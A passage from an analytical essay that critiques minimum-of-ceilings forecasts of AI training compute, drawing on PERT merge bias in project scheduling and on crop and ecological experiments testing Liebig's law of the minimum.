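A Gaussian copula poorly represents disasters that hit every input at once. With a correlation of 0.5, if one input is in the worst tenth of its distribution, the other is in its own worst tenth 32% of the time. For the worst hundredth, this falls to 13%, whereas a deep investment crash would probably link the inputs more tightly than usual. When the forecast is the minimum of several ceilings, this matters most for the low end of its range. Shortfalls that coincide do less harm than the same shortfalls on separate occasions, because only the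 lowest ceiling counts.

### Correlations in place of choices

The 2024 report gives a reason for every correlation it uses.

| Inputs | Correlation | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in power capacity and in chip production | +0.5 | Heavy investment in chips would come with investment in power |
| Growth in power capacity and size of the largest campus | +0.5 | Large new campuses suggest that total power is growing quickly |
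| Growth in power capacity and bandwidth between sites | +0.3 | A large effort on power would probably extend to bandwidth |
| Run length and growth in power capacity | +0.5 | Developers will train for longer if power is scarce |
| Run length and growth in chip production | +0.5 | Developers will train for longer if chips are scarce |
| Run length and growth in chip efficiency | −0.7 | Runs could get longer if chips improve slowly |
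| Stocks of text, images and video, in pairs | +0.7 | Plenty of one kind of data suggests plenty of the others |

Most of these correlations reflect a common cause. Those for run length reflect a decision by developers, and two of them have a sign that doesn't fit the reason given. If developers train for longer when power is scarce, run length should correlate negatively with growth in power, but the table gives +0.5. The correlation with chip production has the same problem, while the one with chip efficiency has the expected sign. The positive signs could be an error in the table alone, or the simulation could have used them too. Checking the model's code, which Epoch AI published, would settle the matter.

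The sign of the correlation mostly affects the width of the range. In a simplified example, a run's power supply (2 to 45 gigawatts) and its length (two to nine months) are both lognormal, and the correlation applies to them directly. The actual model applies it to the growth rate of all American data center capacity. In the example, the 80% interval for the energy available to the run spans a factor of about 60 if the correlation is +0.5, but about 15 if it is −0.5, because long runs then partly make up for scarce power. The median is the same either way. So if the simulation used the printed signs, the power range extends further in both directions than the stated reasoning implies.

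Even with the sign reversed, a correlation would poorly represent a developer's decision about how long to train. At a correlation of −0.5, with power at its 10th percentile, the run would still be shorter than its median length in 23% of cases, although the developer has the most to gain from extending the run when power is scarce. The correlation is also the same whatever the bottleneck is. A developer would train for longer if power or chips were short, but would gain nothing by doing so if the limit were data.

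A model of the decision must also include a drawback to longer runs, or the developer in it would always choose the longest one. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. In a joint optimization, the forecaster would include the drawback in the model and find the best length separately in each simulated case. The forecaster could then reserve the correlation for uncertainty about factors outside the developer's control, which it is suited to describe.

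### How the length of the list matters

Adding a ceiling multiplies the survival probability by another number between 0 and 1, so the minimum can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. Two forecasters with identical views on power, chips, data and latency will disagree if only one of them also includes a funding ceiling.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a developer's 2030 hardware budget has an 80% interval of $50 billion to $800 billion. At the 2024 report's prices, $100 billion of hardware provides about 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months, so the budget adds a fifth ceiling with a median of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If this ceiling is independent of the others, the median of the lowest ceiling falls from 1.0 × 10²⁹ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP halves to 16%.

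But the budget ceiling isn't independent of the others. Epoch AI justified the link between power and chips by saying that both depend on investment, so the model already implicitly includes investment as a common cause. If the budget ceiling is always at the same percentile as the power ceiling, adding it leaves the chance at 32%. The forecast therefore depends on how the ceilings are correlated as well as on how many there are.

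The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* shows how such a link might arise. It argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. On that view, the money ceiling has two very different levels depending on how well AI sells, so a single smooth range would describe it badly.

Construction time is another limit that the four ceilings include only indirectly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built the first stage of its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but such projects more typically take one to two years. Meta's Hyperion campus, planned at over 1.5 gigawatts, was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. A developer who wants several gigawatts on one site in 2030 may therefore have to commit years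 earlier, before knowing whether the other inputs will be available.

Data movement within the cluster could also be a separate ceiling. As more chips join a run of fixed length, more data has to move between them and within each chip every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines this problem for runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, a threshold well below the median of any of the four ceilings. Adding a ceiling for the time chips spend waiting for data, which the 2024 report left out, could therefore change the forecast meaningfully.

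The opposite mistake is to count one limit several times. The 2024 model uses a single growth rate for chip production, although that growth depends on both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If a forecaster listed packaging and memory separately, gave each the interval for chips, and treated them as independent, the estimated chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would fall from 32% to 26% without any new evidence about either. A forecaster who lists many limits therefore needs to model what they have in common.

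### The same error in project schedules

Project planners ran into this problem decades earlier. PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) is a method from the late 1950s for scheduling projects whose tasks take an uncertain time. It replaces each task's duration with its average, then uses the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, as the forecast for the whole project. Where parallel chains meet, the next step has to wait for the latest of them, so the project's length depends on a maximum. Using averages therefore makes the forecast too short, whereas it makes a forecast based on the smallest ceiling too high. Both errors are optimistic.

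Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, measured the error by simulating each project 10,000 times. He began with parallel paths that each took 10 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. PERT's forecast is 10 no matter how many paths there are.

| Parallel paths | Average time until the last one finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 10.55 |
| 3 | 10.86 |
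| 5 | 11.24 |
| 10 | 11.65 |

A second path matters only if it could plausibly finish last. When Van Slyke reduced the second path's average duration from 10 to 8, the expected finish time dropped from about 10.55 to 10.04. Latency has a similarly small effect on the ceilings. Correlation reduces the error here as well. Two separate chains of five tasks took 51.24 units on average, compared with PERT's estimate of 50. When the chains shared some tasks, the average was between 50.80 and 51.09.

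A second path delays the schedule by only 5.5%, while the forecast is off by a factor of two, because the estimates differ in spread. In both settings, adding a second, equally uncertain item shifts the result by a little over half a standard deviation. One standard deviation is a tenth of the duration in the schedule but a factor of six for the power ceiling, so adding a second ceiling like it would lower the typical result by more than 60%.

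PERT's error varies in size across complete networks of tasks. For a sample network from an Air Force handbook, Van Slyke's simulation gave 67 units and PERT gave 66. When he made every duration within a task's range equally likely, which increased the spread, the simulation gave 77.6 and PERT gave 72. In PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis*, an example with three parallel paths takes 24 days on average, but PERT gives 21. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* reports a very large error for an actual project and finds that the error is greatest when parallel paths have similar averages and large variances. The power and chip ceilings come close to meeting these conditions.

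Schedulers call the effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a milestone that depends on two tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The milestone has a 36% chance of being on time, and a third such test would reduce that to 22%. The paper also describes a Coast Guard ship project that had no schedule risk analysis and whose most worrying milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it. Even if each task independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have only a 56% chance.

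Van Slyke also questioned the idea of a single critical path. He proposed a "criticality index", the share of simulated cases in which a task lies on the longest path. In one of his networks, a task that PERT left off the critical path had an index of 72%, while the tasks on PERT's critical path had an index of 27%. The last column of the four-ceiling table shows the same measure. Power is the most likely limit there, but a planner who prepared only for a power shortage would prepare for the wrong problem in about four cases out of ten. Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 simulated cases are enough to estimate such a share to within one percentage point, with 95% probability.

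The comparison is imperfect because a milestone must wait for its last task, whereas one input to a training run can sometimes replace another, which would raise the forecast. But allowing for substitution doesn't remove the statistical error. Van Slyke cites a general result for linear programs, the standard mathematical form of many planning problems. If the available quantities are uncertain, solving the problem once with their averages gives either the correct answer or one that is too optimistic.

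The earlier example of chips and power shows why. In it, 150 chips and 100 units of power produced 120 units of compute. Suppose the power supply is instead equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, so the average is still 100. With 50 units, the best plan is to run 100 chips at half power, which produces 70 units of compute. With 150, every chip runs at full speed, which produces 150. The average is 110, not 120, because the gain from extra power is smaller than the loss from a shortage. A joint optimization therefore also has to be solved again for each simulated case.

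## How crop trials tested the law of the minimum

A minimum-of-ceilings estimate with fixed recipes assumes that plenty of one input can never make up for a shortage of another. Agricultural scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether the same assumption holds for inputs such as water and fertilizer. Unlike forecasters, they can test it by varying two inputs on small plots and weighing the crop.

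### Three equations for one harvest

The German agronomist Carl Sprengel first stated the law of the minimum in 1828, according to *Liebig's Law*, an essay on crop statistics. The chemist Justus von Liebig later made it famous. Under the law, growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the plant's needs, so adding any other nutrient does nothing. Textbooks illustrate it with a barrel with staves of different lengths, which can hold water only up to the top of the shortest one.

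Liebig assumed that yield rises in a straight line with the limiting nutrient until something else becomes the limit. In the early twentieth century, the soil scientist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich replaced the straight line with a curve on which each extra unit of a nutrient adds less than the one before. The mathematician Bernhard Baule extended this to several nutrients by multiplying their curves together. Agricultural economists, meanwhile, mostly used polynomials, which are easy to fit. For water W and nitrogen N, the three rivals are:

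Linear response and plateau: Y = min(a₀ + a₁W, b₀ + b₁N, m)

Mitscherlich–Baule: Y = m × (1 − e^(−k₁(W + w₀))) × (1 − e^(−k₂(N + n₀)))

Quadratic: Y = c₀ + c₁W + c₂N − c₃W² − c₄N² + c₅WN

Y is the yield, m is the highest yield the plot can give, and w₀ and n₀ are the water and nitrogen already in the soil. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

The functions differ most clearly in their contours, the lines that join combinations of water and nitrogen that give the same yield. In the plateau function, each contour is a right angle. From the corner, adding only water or only nitrogen leaves the yield unchanged, so σ is 0. The quadratic's contours are ovals around a single best combination, beyond which more of either input lowers the yield.

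Mitscherlich–Baule contours are rounded. If water and nitrogen each reach 90% of the maximum on their own response curves, the yield is 81% of its maximum. If nitrogen then drops to 85% on its curve, raising water to about 95% keeps the yield the same. But this substitution has a limit, as it does in the CES function when σ is below 1. With water at 50%, no amount of nitrogen can raise the yield above half the maximum.

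### Fitting the functions and following their advice

A researcher can fit the quadratic by ordinary regression. Fitting the Mitscherlich–Baule function requires a computer search for the constants that minimize the squared errors. The plateau function is even harder to fit because the usual calculus-based methods fail at its sharp bends.

Grimm, Paris and Williams, in *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response* (1987), solved this by giving every plot two slack variables, one for water and one for nitrogen. Each measures how far that input's line lies above the plot's predicted yield. A large penalty on the product of the two slacks forces at least one to zero, and the input with zero slack is the limiting one. The program finds the constants that minimize the squared errors.

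For a corn trial in Kansas, the result was

Y = min(2,246 + 453W, 1,954 + 50.7N, 9,047)

with yield in pounds per acre, irrigation water in inches and nitrogen in pounds per acre. With 10 inches of water and 100 pounds of nitrogen, the water line gives about 6,780 pounds of corn and the nitrogen line about 7,020, so water is the limit. Another 40 pounds of nitrogen would add nothing. The quadratic fitted to the same trial predicts that it would add about 950 pounds.

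The two functions lead to very different advice. By the plateau function, a farmer should apply 15 inches of water and 140 pounds of nitrogen, the amounts at which both lines reach the plateau. At the prices Grimm and colleagues used, nitrogen could become seven times as expensive without changing this advice. By the quadratic, a farmer should keep adding each input until the last unit only just pays for itself, which happens at 22.5 inches and 254 pounds. (Mitscherlich–Baule works the same way, with the difference that extra fertilizer never lowers the yield.)

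If the plateau function is right, a farmer who follows the quadratic wastes about $52 an acre on a crop worth about $490. If the quadratic is right, a farmer who follows the plateau function saves that $52 but loses $126 worth of corn. Wrongly assuming a sharp minimum also causes losses, so a forecaster can't treat it as the cautious choice.

### Choosing between functions that fit equally well

Grimm and colleagues fitted both kinds of function to five trials run in the western United States between 1969 and 1972. For each crop, they compared the law of the minimum with the polynomial judged best in an earlier study of the same trials.

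| Crop | Variation explained, plateau | Variation explained, polynomial | Polynomial rejected? | Nitrogen for greatest profit, plateau (lb/acre) | Nitrogen for greatest profit, polynomial (lb/acre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 95% | 94% | yes | 140 | 254 |
| Corn silage | 71% | 76% | no | 120 | 182 |
| Wheat | 76% | 76% | yes | 140 | 143 |
| Cotton | 96% | 93% | yes | 105 | 118 |
| Sugar beets | 62% | 62% | no | 200 | 275 |

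The fits are too close to settle the matter. Paris (1992) points out in *The Return of von Liebig's “Law of the Minimum”* that the F-test can't settle it either, because it can only compare two functions when one is a special case of the other. Researchers use a non-nested test instead. They assume that one function is true and calculate the difference in fit they should then see between it and its rival. If the actual difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from the expected one, they reject the function they assumed was true. They then repeat the test with the roles swapped, so they may reject one function, both or neither.

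In the Grimm study, the test never rejected the plateau function and rejected the polynomial for three of the five crops. The result for silage was close, as the plateau function passed the version of the test adjusted for small samples, with a score of 1.87, but failed the unadjusted version. Ackello-Ogutu, Paris and Williams (1985), in *Testing a von Liebig Crop Response Function against Polynomial Specifications*, had already run such a test on corn with phosphorus and potassium. Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, report that this earlier test also tended to reject the polynomials but not the minimum function.

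But these results don't show that σ is 0. The plateau function differs from the polynomials in two ways: it makes yield level off, and it doesn't let nutrients replace each other. A polynomial could therefore fit worse merely because it has no plateau. Huang (1990), in *Estimation of Montana Winter Wheat Response to Nitrogen and Precipitation*, credits this objection to Frank, Beattie and Embleton, who added a function that has a plateau but allows some substitution.

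In *A Comparison of Alternative Crop Response Models* (1990), Frank, Beattie and Embleton compared the linear plateau, quadratic and Mitscherlich–Baule models on data from well-known corn trials with nitrogen and phosphorus. Mitscherlich–Baule performed best, which implied that one nutrient could only partly replace the other. They also found that a farmer who relied on this model would lose relatively little if it was wrong.

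Two years later, *The von Liebig Hypothesis* (Paris, 1992) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Paris gave each nutrient a Mitscherlich curve but set the yield equal to the lower curve instead of multiplying the two, as Mitscherlich–Baule does. When both curves are at 90% of their maximum, his function gives 90% of the maximum yield, whereas Mitscherlich–Baule gives 81%. Chambers and Lichtenberg report that the tests rejected the quadratic, the square-root function and Liebig's straight lines at the 1% level and Mitscherlich–Baule at the 5% level, but did not reject Paris's curved minimum.

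The straight-line functions did worse in both studies, but the evidence against substitution rests on a fairly narrow margin in one dataset. The result also depends on which functions the researcher tests. *A comparison of alternative production function models using non-nested hypothesis tests* (Embleton, 1987) compared five functions, including the quadratic and Liebig's, and favored the translog, a flexible function with quadratic terms in the logarithms of the inputs. The translog allowed substitution and showed a plateau only for phosphorus.

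A function flexible enough to take almost any shape would avoid having to choose candidate functions, but it needs very good data. Huang tried one on 900 observations of Montana wheat and found them too noisy. He got a plausible curve only after trimming the data to 388 observations, and he acknowledged that the result was inconclusive.

### A test of the corners themselves

In *A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000), Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs tested for right-angled contours without assuming any particular curve. They used 12 wheat and corn trials from the same collection as the Grimm study. Each trial had five levels of water and five of nitrogen, with crops grown at 13 of the 25 possible combinations. Most combinations had at least two plots, so the researchers could measure how much yields varied by chance.

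If nitrogen limits the yield on one plot, a plot with the same nitrogen and more water must give the same yield, apart from chance. Likewise, extra nitrogen must not change the yield where water is the limit. Which plots should match depends on where the corners of the contours lie, and nobody knows that in advance. Berck and colleagues therefore listed all 82 patterns that the 13 combinations could distinguish. For each pattern, they required equal predicted yields for the matching plots and measured how much worse the fit became.

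In 8 of the 12 trials, all 82 patterns fitted significantly worse than the unrestricted averages. One of these trials barely exceeded the cutoff, scoring 21.5 against 21.0, but the worst scored 85.8. In the other four trials, at least one pattern was consistent with the law.

A second test checked whether yield on the flat stretches changed on average from one matching plot to the next. In every trial, at least one pattern passed. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a rise on one stretch can cancel a fall on another, and only one pattern in 82 had to pass. Substitution could explain the eight poor fits, but so could harm from too much water, since the law in this form doesn't allow an extra input to reduce the yield.

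Berck and colleagues limited their conclusion to experimental plots of this size. Size matters because the many plants in a plot may not all face the same shortage.

### How sharp limits average into a curve

Berck and Helfand's *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (1988, published in a journal in 1990) showed that a field can respond smoothly even if every plant in it obeys the law of the minimum exactly. Suppose a farmer spreads nitrogen evenly, but some patches of soil hold more water than others. Extra nitrogen helps only the patches that have water to spare. As the farmer adds more, fewer patches respond, so the field's yield rises more and more slowly.

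In symbols, let each patch yield min(N, W), in units chosen so that a plant needs equal amounts of both. The field's gain from one more unit of nitrogen is the share of patches where W is greater than N. If water varies evenly from 0 to 10 units, that share is 1 − N/10, and adding up the gains gives

Y = N − N²/20

which is a quadratic. With 5 units of nitrogen, the field yields 3.75 units. The average patch also has 5 units of water, so a calculation from averages would give 5. This is the same optimism that comes from taking the smallest central estimate of several uncertain ceilings.

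Berck and Helfand found that an exponential distribution of water, with many dry patches and few wet ones, produces Mitscherlich's curve. A Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail of very wet patches, produces the Cobb–Douglas function, for which σ is 1. A researcher who saw only the total harvest could therefore measure substantial substitution between inputs even if no individual plant can substitute one for another.

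A farmer can in fact replace some water with nitrogen. If every patch in the example loses 10% of its water, about 6.5% more nitrogen restores the harvest, because the wetter patches make up for the drier ones. Which function is more useful depends on how much the farmer knows about the soil. Berck and Helfand cite a 1976 study by Richard Perrin, in which the plateau function led to slightly higher profits when farmers knew the soil of each area, while the quadratic led to much higher profits when they knew only averages.

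Limits can also vary over time. In *A Cox parametric bootstrap test of the von Liebig hypotheses*, Kaitibie, Nganje and colleagues (2007) studied how much weight livestock gained from different amounts of forage. A straight line up to a randomly varying plateau fit the data better than another version of Liebig's law.

A company with many data centers resembles the uneven field. Some sites may be short of power and others short of chips, so the company's total can respond gradually to either input even if each site has a sharp limit. Economists see the same effect when they add up the output of many firms. But a company can move chips to where the power is more easily than a farmer can move water between patches of soil. The more freely the company can move its chips, the more it behaves like a single large site.

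### A phosphorus threshold in barley

Growing plants in pots of well-mixed soil avoids most of the unevenness of a field. Clayton, Lemanski and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)*, grew barley in a greenhouse with six levels of nitrogen and six of phosphorus, using eight pots for each of the 36 combinations. They used very poor soil from deep in a mine so that the fertilizer would supply nearly all the nutrients. After 48 days they dried and weighed the plants. Their analysis included the 222 of 288 pots that still had all three seedlings.

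In pots with 0.25 millimoles of phosphorus or less, extra nitrogen generally had no effect on growth. Above that level, nitrogen increased growth strongly and more phosphorus made little or no difference. The limiting nutrient switched from phosphorus to nitrogen, much as Liebig's law predicts. The next phosphorus level tested was 50% higher, so the switch could have happened anywhere between the two levels.

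Clayton and colleagues also compared each result with the growth they would expect if the nutrients acted independently, which they calculated by multiplying the proportional gain from nitrogen alone by the gain from phosphorus alone. The Mitscherlich–Baule function makes the same prediction, since nitrogen raises the yield by the same percentage at every level of phosphorus. Above the threshold, the plants grew more than predicted. Ecologists would call this synergy, but a sharp minimum also produces it, because when both nutrients are short, plants grow much more only if both are added.

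The law doesn't explain all of the experiment's results. When phosphorus was scarce, growth peaked where the two nutrients were in balance and then fell as nitrogen increased, whereas a right-angled contour would imply that the extra nitrogen had no effect. The experiment measured young plants in pots, and the grain harvest in a field might respond differently.

### What a forecaster should vary

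Testing whether one input can substitute for another requires varying both. Chambers and Lichtenberg found yield plateaus in a three-year corn trial in Maryland, but they couldn't test whether nutrients replace each other because the trial varied only nitrogen fertilizer. A forecaster who adds chips to a cluster until its output stops rising has the same problem. The forecaster can tell from the plateau that something else has become the limit, but not whether more chips could have made up for a shortage of power before that point.

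The hypothetical chips from earlier, which run at 70% speed on half power, show what to look for. The table gives the highest output for each combination.

| Chips | 100 units of power | 140 units of power | 200 units of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 140 | 116 | 140 | 140 |
| 200 | 140 | 164 | 200 |
| 300 | 140 | 196 | 240 |

Output can stay flat when either input increases. With 100 chips, extra power doesn't raise it, and with 100 units of power, neither does going from 200 to 300 chips. Someone who tested only those combinations would conclude that the inputs can't replace each other.

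The contour for 140 units of output shows that chips and power can partly replace each other. If they could not, the contour would have a single corner, at 140 chips and 140 units of power. But 200 chips and 100 units of power give the same output, so 60 extra chips replace 40 units of power. The contour has two flat stretches with a slope between them, and a forecaster can find the slope only by testing combinations where both inputs are fairly scarce.

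The crop trials also suggest that the forecaster should repeat each measurement, because noise can hide a corner in the contours, and should test single clusters before company totals, because averaging can hide one too. The operator must also be free to adjust everything else at each combination of the two inputs. If the experimenter keeps every working chip at full power, each cell in the table is the smaller of the two inputs, and the contours are right angles even if the hardware could have traded one input for the other.

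## How ecologists test for limitation by several nutrients at once

Ecologists who study wild plants and algae often run a smaller version of the crop trial, with only two levels of each nutrient. In a factorial experiment on nitrogen and phosphorus, they add nitrogen to some plots, phosphorus to others, both to a third group and neither to the control plots. Four treatments are too few to trace a contour, but the experiment is cheap enough that researchers have repeated it at hundreds of sites on land, in lakes and at sea. The results show how often a single scarce nutrient limits growth in nature.

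### Four patterns from four treatments

Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, sort the outcomes into patterns. The yields below are invented.

| Pattern | Control | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation, by nitrogen | 100 | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Serial limitation, nitrogen first | 100 | 160 | 100 | 240 |
| Independent co-limitation | 100 | 160 | 150 | 240 |
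| Simultaneous co-limitation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A fixed-proportions function can produce three of the four patterns. Under single limitation, nitrogen is scarce and phosphorus is plentiful. Under serial limitation, added nitrogen raises growth until phosphorus runs short, so phosphorus helps only plots that also get nitrogen. The simultaneous pattern appears if the two supplies start exactly in balance, at the corner of a contour. Independent co-limitation contradicts the law of the minimum, because under that law at most one of the two nutrients can raise growth when added alone. It is therefore the most informative pattern for a forecaster who wants to know whether σ is 0.

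Many papers instead report synergy, a joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. As with the barley, a sharp minimum can also produce synergy. It does so in the serial row, where the joint gain is 140 and the separate gains add up to 60.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) combined 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 land experiments. In all three environments, adding either nitrogen or phosphorus alone raised growth on average, and adding both raised it significantly more. Elser and colleagues think the most likely reason is that adding one nutrient quickly makes the other scarce, which implies that natural supplies of the two are fairly close to balance.

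However, an average can't show which pattern each site follows. If half the sites lacked only nitrogen and the other half only phosphorus, each nutrient alone would still raise average growth. Harpole and colleagues therefore classified each of the 641 studies in the same collection that used all four treatments.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% |
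| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% |
| A negative response of some kind | 95 | 15% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |

They add the first two rows together and conclude that Liebig's law fails in at least one study in four. But a sharp minimum can explain the first row, so the law clearly fails in closer to one in ten. The negative responses are also hard to reconcile with the law. In 59 of those studies, one nutrient alone reduced growth and adding both reversed the loss. Neither fixed proportions nor the CES function allows extra input to reduce output.

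The shares depend heavily on what counts as a response. Harpole and colleagues required growth at least 38.5% above the control, because that threshold best reproduced the results of ordinary significance tests in the 124 studies that reported enough detail. With a lower threshold, many more studies show independent co-limitation. Classification is also uncertain in small experiments. *Nutrient Addition Dramatically Accelerates Microbial Community Succession*, a study of plots near a retreating glacier, had too few data to distinguish simultaneous from independent co-limitation.

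The threshold is high enough that meaningful substitution between nutrients can go undetected. If growth follows a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.3, and two nutrients start in balance, even an unlimited dose of one would raise growth by only 35%. The study would therefore count as simultaneous co-limitation, just as it would if σ were 0, but a 35% gain would matter to someone forecasting a training run.

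### More nutrients, more limits

An experiment can detect limitation only by the nutrients it adds. *Grassland productivity limited by multiple nutrients* (2015) reports on 42 sites on five continents where researchers added nitrogen, phosphorus, and a mixture of potassium and trace nutrients, alone and in combination. Nutrients limited growth at 31 of the 42 sites, and pairs of nutrients co-limited it at more than half of the 42.

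*Anaemic Streams*, a 2026 study of the algae-bearing films in 40 streams, provides stronger evidence against a sharp minimum. Growth responded to at least one nutrient or combination in about 33 streams (83%). Nitrogen alone raised growth in 27 streams, iron in 17, phosphorus in 14 and zinc in 9. These add up to 67 responses to single nutrients in about 33 streams, so many streams must have responded to two or more nutrients given separately.

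The open ocean fits the law better. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) reports that nitrogen was the first limit in 39% of experiments and iron in 32%, while the two were co-limiting in 9%. Browning and Moore use "independent co-limitation" for cases where growth needs both nutrients, which Harpole and colleagues call simultaneous. The co-limited sites often lie between the nitrogen-limited and iron-limited regions, where one would expect supplies of the two to be close to balance. However, most experiments in the Southern Ocean added only iron, so they could not have detected co-limitation.

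Browning and Moore also tested a method much like a minimum-of-ceilings estimate. Phytoplankton, the drifting algae and bacteria that live by photosynthesis, need about 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus, and much less iron. Dividing each nutrient's concentration by the amount they need gives a ceiling on growth, and the nutrient with the lowest ceiling is predicted to be limiting. The prediction matched the experiment in 73.6% of cases. In another 15.7%, the predicted nutrient was limiting together with a second one. The prediction was completely wrong in one case.

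So the smallest ceiling is a good guide to which nutrient to add first, but less useful for predicting the gain from adding several. Net growth averaged 0.03 per day with no added nutrients, 0.20 with one, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three. Part of this increase is due to temperature, because researchers tested more combinations in warm water, where phytoplankton grow faster.

### Two laboratory tests of the law

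A field experiment usually measures a whole community of species. Laboratory cultures can show whether a single species obeys the law. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, grew a green alga under shortages of carbon dioxide and phosphorus and compared several models of its growth. The two main rivals were:

Multiplicative: growth = m × C/(C + K₁) × P/(P + K₂)

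Liebig: growth = m × the smaller of C/(C + K₁) and P/(P + K₂)

Here m is the maximum growth rate, C and P are the concentrations of carbon dioxide and phosphorus, and K₁ and K₂ are the concentrations at which their respective fractions equal one half. As in the dispute over corn, one model multiplies the two response curves and the other uses whichever is lower.

The multiplicative model fitted better than Liebig's law, scoring −250 against −245 on a measure that adjusts for the number of parameters, where lower is better. By the usual conversion, that gap favors the multiplicative model by about 12 to 1. But the concentrations were too low to measure, so Spijkerman and colleagues calculated them, partly from the same growth rates that the models were fitted to.

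They also cite an experiment in which adding phosphorus raised growth 3.8-fold and adding both phosphorus and carbon dioxide raised it 4.8-fold, while carbon dioxide alone did not help. They count this against Liebig's law, but the law predicts this serial pattern. The case against the law therefore rests mostly on the difference in fit.

Trautwein, Feenders and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium*, spent five years growing one species of bacterium at 415 combinations of ammonium (its nitrogen source) and phosphate levels. Much of the growth they measured differed from the predictions of Liebig's law, and they attribute the difference to synergy between nutrients.

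Results from their more detailed cultures seem to fit the law better where ammonium was low. At 0.5 millimoles of ammonium per liter, raising phosphate about 17-fold did not increase the peak density of bacteria, which fell from 0.92 to 0.58. With phosphate held at the lowest of those levels, quadrupling ammonium raised the density from 0.92 to 3.26, and quadrupling ammonium again left the density at 3.24. The law predicts this plateau but not the fall with extra phosphate.

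The wider test has a flaw that also matters to forecasters. Trautwein and colleagues calculated the ceiling for each nutrient from the median growth across all levels of the other, including levels where the other was scarce. Suppose growth equals the smaller of two supplies, and each supply ranges evenly from 0 to 10. When nitrogen is at 10, median growth is only 5, and the same is true of phosphorus. The method would predict growth of 5 with both at 10, when the true figure is 10. Some of the apparent synergy could therefore come from calculating each ceiling without requiring the other nutrient to be plentiful.

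### How adaptation brings several limits together

Simultaneous co-limitation would be a rare coincidence if nothing pushed nutrient supplies towards balance. In 1985, the ecologists Bloom, Chapin and Mooney used an analogy with economics to explain how plants might balance them. A plant with plenty of nitrogen but little phosphorus can grow faster by shifting effort from collecting nitrogen to collecting phosphorus, and it keeps gaining from this shift until both nutrients limit its growth.

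The laboratory alga shifted its effort in this way. When carbon dioxide was low, cells short of phosphorus could take it up about 20 times as fast as cells with plenty. Cells with a high capacity to take up phosphorus tended to have a low capacity to take up carbon dioxide. Spijkerman and colleagues think this is because the proteins that carry each nutrient into the cell compete for space on its surface.

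For example, suppose a plant has 12 units of energy, each unit of energy collects one unit of either of two nutrients, and growth equals the smaller of the two amounts collected. The plant grows most when it spends 6 units of energy on each nutrient, which gives growth of 6. A researcher then triples the amount of one or both nutrients that each unit of energy collects.

| | Control | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both |
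|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant adjusts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After the plant adjusts | 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If only nitrogen becomes easier to collect, the adjusted plant uses 3 units of energy to collect nitrogen and 9 to collect phosphorus, and gets 9 units of each. The same plant shows simultaneous co-limitation at first and independent co-limitation later, although its growth always depends only on the scarcer nutrient. Harpole and colleagues found independent co-limitation more often in longer experiments, which fits this account but could also reflect a change of species.

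More generally, if a unit of energy collects n units of nitrogen or p units of phosphorus, growth under the best plan is

12 × n × p / (n + p)

which is a CES function with σ = 0.5. The plant can't use one nutrient in place of the other, but it can respond to a shortage by changing how it spends its energy. This works only if more effort brings in more of the scarce nutrient. If the soil holds no more phosphorus, the sharp limit returns.

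### Communities that change their species

A community can also adjust by changing its mix of species. Harpole and colleagues credit Danger and colleagues (2008) with showing that this makes a community co-limited even if every species obeys Liebig's law. Suppose one unit of species A needs 2 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus, and species B needs the reverse. With 30 units of each nutrient, a community that uses up both contains 10 units of A and 10 of B, or 20 in total. Adding 3 units of nitrogen changes the mix to 12 of A and 9 of B, or 21 in total. Adding 3 units of phosphorus instead gives 9 of A and 12 of B, which is also 21.

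The species work like the two power settings in the earlier chip example, where running some chips at full power and others at half power used up both inputs. The community can adjust only while the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio is between 1:2 and 2:1. Outside that range, only one species is left, and a single nutrient again limits growth.

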